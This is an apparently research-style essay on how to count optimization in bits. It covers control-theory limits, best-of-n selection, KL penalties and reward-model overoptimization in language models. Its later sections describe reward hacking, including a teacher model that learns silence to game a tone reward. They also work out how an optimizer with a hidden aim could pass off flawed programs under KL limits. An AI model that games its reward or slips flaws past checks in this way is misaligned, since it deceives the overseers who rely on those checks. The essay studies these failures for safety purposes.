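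Langberg and Effros prove that one bit can also have a large effect in a network whose behavior never depends on the past. In their construction, one sender transmits the letters a, b, A and B while another transmits zeros and ones. The receiver can't tell a from b when the digit is 0, or A from B when the digit is 1. A helper who has seen both messages in advance uses one bit to tell the first sender whether to swap upper and lower case throughout the message. Swapping reverses which letters are ambiguous, so in one of the two versions at most half the letters are ambiguous, however long the message is.

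Their network also needs a fixed number of one-bit links from the helper to the receiver. But if we add the links one at a time, at least one of them must increase what the network can carry. The proof requires the chance of error to be low for every possible message. Langberg and Effros leave open whether the result holds when only the average chance of error has to be low.

### Are locks a special case?

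Some readers felt the password example was a cheat. One argued that if the whole world worked like a lock there would be magic, since a short formula or gesture could have enormous results. The reply was that a little knowledge often goes a long way. Knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, for example, lets people make huge amounts of fertilizer and explosives. The objector answered that this is knowledge of the laws of nature, and that a chemist also has to know what is in each tank. The amount of that second kind of knowledge needed, the objector said, grows roughly in proportion to the output.

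In response to the dispute, *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) models the world as one long string of binary digits that changes only by reversible steps, because the laws of physics don't seem to destroy information. A lock in this world can't copy a message over the digits already at its destination, since that would erase them. It has to swap digits instead, and it uses up specially prepared digits as fuel.

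The simplest such lock compares two digits and swaps two others if they match, which takes three instructions. Each instruction names three digits. In a world of a million digits, naming one takes 20 bits, so describing the whole lock takes 180 bits, even though it moves only one digit of the message. This suggests that a short key is powerful only when combined with a lot of other knowledge. One reader made the same point about a stolen game account, which would be little use to a thief who knew nothing about the game. But the other knowledge may take few bits to describe, since regular rules have short descriptions and someone can use an account without ever seeing the game's source code.

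The objection that a password only releases influence the world already makes available seems right. But this should hardly reassure a user facing an adversarial optimizer, because people deliberately put locks on valuable things. The examples dr s gives are bank passwords, safe combinations and nuclear launch codes.

### A limit on removing disorder

A theorem in control theory seems to support Wentworth's original conjecture. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd compare controllers that observe a system before acting on it with controllers that act blindly. They prove that each bit of information a controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy from the system.

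Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the controller's action. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ (largest blind reduction) + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy removed, and I(X;C) is the information gathered. The largest blind reduction is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove, starting from any distribution of states. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a proof that takes four steps:

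1. Consider only the cases where the controller takes one particular action. In these cases it does just what a blind controller that always took that action would do, starting from whichever states lead to it. It therefore removes no more entropy than the largest blind reduction.
2. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − (largest blind reduction), where H(X|C) is the average entropy of X once we know the action.
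3. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
4. Combining these and subtracting from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the information gathered.

Their main example is nearly the same as Wentworth's exclusive or. A controller can flip a binary digit or leave it alone. If the digit starts as a fair coin toss, a controller that can't observe it removes no entropy. One that observes it perfectly can always turn it into a 0, which removes 1 bit. If the controller's sensor is wrong one time in ten, it gathers 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

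### Why the password doesn't break the theorem

Unlike entropy, capacity distinguishes an agent that gets whichever result it wants from one that is stuck with a single result, because capacity covers all the goals the agent might have had. In Wentworth's password example, a sender without the password almost always produces a string of zeros, so the outcome has almost no entropy to remove. The outcome also has no entropy when the sender knows the password but always wants the same message.

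Suppose a 50-bit password lets the agent overwrite a million random digits. An agent that observes the password can then remove a million bits of entropy. The theorem allows this because its blind baseline covers every starting distribution, including one where the password is always the same. A blind agent that happened to use that password would also remove a million bits, so the limit for an agent that observes the password is 1,000,050 bits, which is no real restriction.

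Comparing the two agents from the same starting distribution would be more useful, but then the limit of one bit removed per bit observed fails even for entropy. *Proof Explained* describes a machine that holds a string of five binary digits. If the agent enters the same string, the machine resets to 00000. If not, it jumps to a random string other than 00000. Suppose the machine starts in one of two states with equal probability. An agent that observes the state can always reset the machine, which removes 1 bit of entropy and leaves none. A blind agent's best guess is wrong half the time, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.5. Observing one bit therefore lowers the final entropy by about 3.5 bits.

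We can still use the theorem to show that an agent must have observed something. Consider a version of the machine in which a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged. No blind agent can remove more than 1 bit from any starting distribution, so an agent that removes 2.17 bits must have gathered at least 1.17 bits of information. This lower bound can be far below what the agent actually observed, since an agent that sees four of the five digits of a random string also removes 2.17 bits.

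Restricting what an optimizer can observe therefore doesn't reliably reduce its influence in proportion. Touchette and Lloyd's limit is informative when blind action can achieve little from any starting state, as with the controller that can only flip a digit, but it is almost uninformative when there are locks.

### Starting something and choosing what it does

An optimizer may not need to observe anything if a small action can start a powerful process. A reader of Wentworth's theorem about distance imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then optimizes the whole world. Sending the code counts as a fairly small amount of optimization, because the chance of producing those lines at random isn't all that small.

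Wentworth agreed, but replied that the sender hasn't chosen the superintelligence's goal, which would take more bits. With only a few bits, nobody can steer the world to a specific target unless it was already fairly likely to end up there.

Suppose the program is already on the server and has an even chance of running. If it runs, it will pursue one of about a billion (2^30) equally likely goals. Making sure that it runs takes 1 bit, and making sure that it also pursues one particular goal takes 31 bits in total.

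Wentworth's distinction is correct, but how reassuring it is depends on what the process would do by default. If 999 in 1,000 of the possible goals would be disastrous for the user, an optimizer aiming for any disaster doesn't need the other 30 bits. Starting the program only doubles the chance of disaster, from just under 50% to 99.9%, so the one-bit cap holds, but the base rate was already very high.

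A limit on bits therefore restricts which outcomes an optimizer can single out, but it doesn't limit how much those outcomes matter. Suppose an accident has a probability of one in a million under the reference distribution, and a one-bit cap lets this rise to two in a million. If the accident would cost $1 million, the optimizer can add at most $1 to the average cost. If it would cost $1 trillion, the optimizer can add up to $1 million. The user has to estimate the cost of the accident separately, because the number of bits doesn't depend on it.

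## What selection and training of language models show

With language models, researchers can measure both the bits of optimization and some of the harm it does. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, and these probabilities serve as the reference distribution. Developers then optimize the model's answers against a score, usually from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The score is always somewhat wrong, and heavy optimization tends to exploit its errors. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. If they also have a better measure of quality, they can see how many bits, under each way of counting, it takes before quality starts to fall.

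### Choosing the best of n

The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the model and returns the one with the highest score. It applies at most log₂ n bits of optimization, which is 4 bits for n = 16.

The KL divergence is smaller. Let v be the proportion of the reference distribution that scores no higher than a given answer. If answers never tie or repeat, the best of n draws makes the answer at v exactly nv^(n−1) times as likely, and the average of ln v over the answers returned is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

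ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many draws we take, we can at most return the better answer every time, which is 1 bit of optimization, but the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases.

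The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. With n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Long answers are usually unlikely to repeat, but answers to a yes-or-no question often do. The cap of log₂ n bits is also loose when repeats are likely, since a probability that starts at 1/2 can at most double.

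Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n draws beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. For n = 16, this limit is 94%. But the comparison uses the same score that was used to select the best draw, so the figure doesn't reflect the score's errors.

### Where quality peaks

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict how the gold model would compare pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model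 itself in many small steps so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

gain from best-of-n = d(a − bd)

gain from reinforcement learning = d(a − b ln d),

where the constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

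On these curves, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. A proxy that does best at 19 draws (2 nats) would therefore lose all its benefit by about 8,100 draws (8 nats). For reinforcement learning, the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

For a given method and proxy, KL divergence predicted well when quality would fall. It was a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for similar gains. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. Some of the divergence in reinforcement learning probably has nothing to do with quality. A model that learns to open every answer with a greeting it used to give once in 1,024 answers has a divergence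 of 10 bits, even if the greeting makes no difference to quality. Conversely, Gao and colleagues warned that a small, targeted change could alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't help in their setting. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they suspected this result was sensitive to the training settings.

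*Direct alignment* methods train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits them. The curve's error in predicting how often GPT-4 would prefer the model's answers was half that of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons the proxies learned from, M, between 600 and 300,000, and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers apiece. Their theory is that the achievable gain grows like

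√min(ln M, K),

where K is the KL divergence in nats. Beyond a K of roughly ln M, further optimization has no more information about quality to draw on.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence that extra data brings sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the gain were simply proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The same form fitted both best-of-n and idealized training with a KL penalty.

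The square root of K has a simple explanation. Suppose quality under the reference distribution follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, the average gain is then at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t gives

average gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The argument also applies to losses, so one bit of KL divergence (0.69 nats) can move average quality by at most 1.18 standard deviations in either direction. A KL limit therefore protects the user against a large average loss, provided that very bad answers are as rare as a bell curve implies.

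### A high score for almost no divergence

That protection disappears if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, meaning that the probability of a score above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that an optimizer can then make the average score arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

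If a policy makes scores above a very high threshold t occur with probability c/t, its average score rises by at least about c, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) times the log of the factor by which those scores became more likely. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that log grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

For example, suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1, which makes the average score 2. Scores above a million have a probability of one in a trillion. An optimizer that raises that probability to 1 in 100,000 increases the average score from 2 to about 22. The KL divergence is about 0.0002 bits, but the worst-case ratio is 10 million, or 23 bits. A one-bit cap on the worst-case ratio could at most have doubled the average score, to 4.

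If these extreme scores come from errors, the answers are no better on average than before, because 99,999 times in 100,000 the optimizer behaves like the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name may mislead, since the theorem shows that a huge score can come with no real gain, but not whether the rare high-scoring answers do any damage.

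A quantilizer, which picks at random from answers that score above a threshold, has the same weakness. If the score's errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of the chosen answers returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. A worst-case cap limits the harm, but it can't make the score informative about quality.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two actual reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

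Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched directly for sequences that Starling would rate highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above Llama's average, but Llama's probability of writing it was about 2^-1,933. Returning it 1% of the time would use about 19 bits of KL divergence and add only 0.02 points to the average score. The worst-case ratio would be about 1,926 bits.

So these reward models don't seem to allow the heavy-tailed trick, although no search could cover all the possible sequences. Future scores may allow it. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so an agent that trades for profit would have a heavy-tailed score. Limiting the score to a fixed range would prevent the trick, but once a loss reached the bottom of the range, the agent would have no reason to keep it from growing.

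Light tails aren't enough to prevent overoptimization either. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, if quality itself has no upper limit. In the gold-model experiments, however, quality eventually fell, probably because errors weren't independent of quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and the score is exactly right for very good and very bad answers but noisy for average ones. If the noise is large enough, most of the highest scores will go to average answers with large positive errors, even though the score has no bias at any level of quality.

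### Staying close to an imitator

The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the reference model. Developers usually want the optimized model to behave much like people they trust, but they can only measure its distance from a model that imitates those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that staying close to the imitator may not be enough to keep the optimized model's behavior close to that of the people.

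Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and an imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it can't rule the action out. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.0014 bits, so the imitation is excellent. An optimizer that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted person, because the optimizer sometimes does something the person never does.

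Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is another that behaves identically until some new kind of event happens, then pursues a high score. If the instructions for the switch take Δ bits, the second program has at least 2^-Δ times the weight of the first. Past behavior can't distinguish them, because the event has never happened. After the event, an optimizer can switch to pursuing the score for the rest of its lifetime, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits.

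More training data barely helps, because the description length of the simplest event yet to happen grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This problem affects every count that uses the imitator as its reference, because the imitator gives the unwanted behavior too high a base rate. A tight worst-case cap would still limit the damage much better than a KL limit of the same size, which can let an extremely rare behavior become fairly common.

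The theorem describes an ideal that no real model reaches, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. The original Mixtral played the student and was also the reference model. The teacher had a fixed KL divergence budget of either 10 nats (14 bits) or 20 nats (29 bits) for each conversation of up to 256 tokens.

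The teacher learned to stay silent because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward, and silence leaves room for many more exchanges. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used most of it in the first few turns. After that, the reference model assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. In longer conversations, the same total budget produced at least as large a share of empty turns, so a limit stated per token would have looked stricter there without being stricter.

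GPT-3.5 judged pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. The training used few runs, and silence is far from a disaster. But 10 nats is enough to make a behavior with a probability of 1 in 22,000 certain, and it seems unlikely that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent like this. The imitator apparently gave silence a much higher probability than it has among the people it learned from.

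Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, though nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. It keeps every explanation of the person's behavior that remains plausible enough, gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so an optimizer's divergence and worst-case ratio are no larger when measured against the person than against the imitator.

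### Penalties stricter than KL

Since KL divergence can miss large increases in rare answers, several researchers have turned to a count between it and the worst-case ratio. The *average ratio* is the average, over the optimizer's answers, of how much likelier each became:

C = Σ P(x) · P(x)/R(x).

C omits the log used in KL divergence, so an answer that has become a million times likelier counts as a million instead of about 20. Penalizing C amounts to penalizing the chi-squared divergence.

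C limits how far errors in the score can mislead the user. Let e(x) be the size of the error for answer x. The average error after optimization is the average of (P/R)·e under the reference distribution, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error ≤ √C × √(average of e² under the reference).

The second factor is the typical error on ordinary answers, which the developer can estimate from samples. If this error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 4, the average error after optimization is at most 0.1. KL divergence gives no such guarantee unless the developer also knows something about the tails of the errors.

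For best-of-n without repeated answers, C is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The table gives all the counts in bits.

| Number of draws | KL divergence | Log of the average ratio | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 3.05 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 8.56 | 9.00 | 10 |
| 60,000 | 14.43 | 14.87 | 15.87 |

With best-of-n, the counts never differ by more than 1.44 bits, so experiments with this method alone can hardly show which count best predicts harm. In reinforcement learning, the counts can differ greatly.

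Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used this approach to explain why best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows. More draws are more likely to include a good answer, but they also increase the possible loss from errors, which can reach about √n times the typical error. They proved that the loss grows this fast in some cases. In the example with a typical error of 0.05, the limit on the loss is 0.14 for 16 draws, but for 1,024 draws it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

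InferenceTimePessimism instead penalizes the average ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability. It makes an answer's probability proportional to its reference probability times the amount by which its score exceeds some threshold, and never returns answers below the threshold. Because this multiplier grows only linearly with the score, the method also limits how much more likely any answer can become. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, no answer becomes more than 11 times as likely, whereas an ordinary KL penalty of the same strength could make one up to 22,000 times as likely. Drawing more samples can't push the method's performance below its guaranteed level.

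Huang and colleagues tested the new method with the language model Phi-3-Mini, four reward models and 8,192 draws. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the tests weren't statistically significant. The penalty seems most useful when the reward model is weak, which is also when a developer is least likely to know how many draws are safe.

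Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favorable view of best-of-n by judging answers by how often they beat others rather than by their average reward. On this measure, best-of-n with the right n is as good as any method can be, although too large an n still leads to reward hacking. The chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than their own variant, which penalizes

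Σ max(0, P(x) − M·R(x)),

the probability in excess of M times the reference. If this excess is zero, the worst-case ratio is at most M. If it is s, any set of answers E has a probability of at most M·R(E) + s. With M = 2 and s = 0.001, an event that used to happen once in a million tries could still happen about once in a thousand. That hardly affects how often the answers win, but it would matter a great deal to a user worried about rare dangerous answers.

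Another approach is to limit the score itself, which lets a KL penalty cap how much more likely any answer can become. If scores range from 0 to B and training with a KL penalty of strength β reaches its optimum, no answer becomes more than e^(B/β) times as likely. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested bounded scores on ARGS, a method that uses a reward model to steer a language model's choice of each token. As the steering got stronger, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the alternative fell below 40%. A tight enough limit on the reward for each token prevented this.

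These methods still need tuning. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, and introduced an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the best stopping point. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) bounds the loss from choosing among samples with a model of people's preferences between pairs of answers. The bound is again proportional to the model's error times a measure of how well the reference covers good answers.

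### Imperfect scores and hidden aims

Nearly all of these experiments measure average quality, which can't distinguish a slightly worse answer from a disaster. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two baselines for comparison. The first is the outcome if nobody deployed the agent, and the second, typically far worse, is the outcome if events took a course unrelated to human preferences. Performance is catastrophic when the agent undoes benefits that people had already achieved, so a drop of a few percentage points on mathematics problems is not catastrophic.

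Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argued in an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), that a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe with almost any fixed goal that rewards outcomes. They counted the bits of information about human preferences that a safe goal must contain. If even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome, the goal has to cover something like a million possibilities, so it needs a correspondingly large number of bits. Random behavior is safe in their model because causing a catastrophe takes skill. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a goal with very little information can still bring some benefit if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to simple behavior.

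The large number of bits depends on the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes (or groups of similar outcomes) are independent of each other. Human preferences are surely more regular than that. But the model shows why harmless results with weak optimizers are limited evidence about strong ones.

A more basic limitation is that these experiments test imperfect scores, not an optimizer with a hidden aim. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring sample, and the score's errors don't serve anyone's purpose. Gao and colleagues wrote that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that were.

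To test a hidden aim, experimenters would need a set of answers that pass the user's test but serve a second goal, such as working programs with a particular security flaw. They would measure the base rate of these answers, give an optimizer the second goal, and let it choose under equal limits on each count. They would then record how often the optimizer returned flawed programs and how much damage those programs could do.

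The counts lead to different predictions for such a test. Suppose 1% of working programs have the flaw. An optimizer that picks from 16 random working programs can return a flawed one 14.9% of the time, just under its worst-case cap of 16%. A model trained with the second goal could have the same KL divergence, 2.65 bits, and return a flawed program about 55% of the time. If trained models came close to that figure, a KL limit would be a poor safeguard even against a flaw this common.

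The experimenters would also have to vary who writes the candidates, because the cap protects the user only if the untrusted optimizer doesn't write the 16 programs. In the best-of-n experiments, the model that generates the candidates has no objective that depends on which one is selected.
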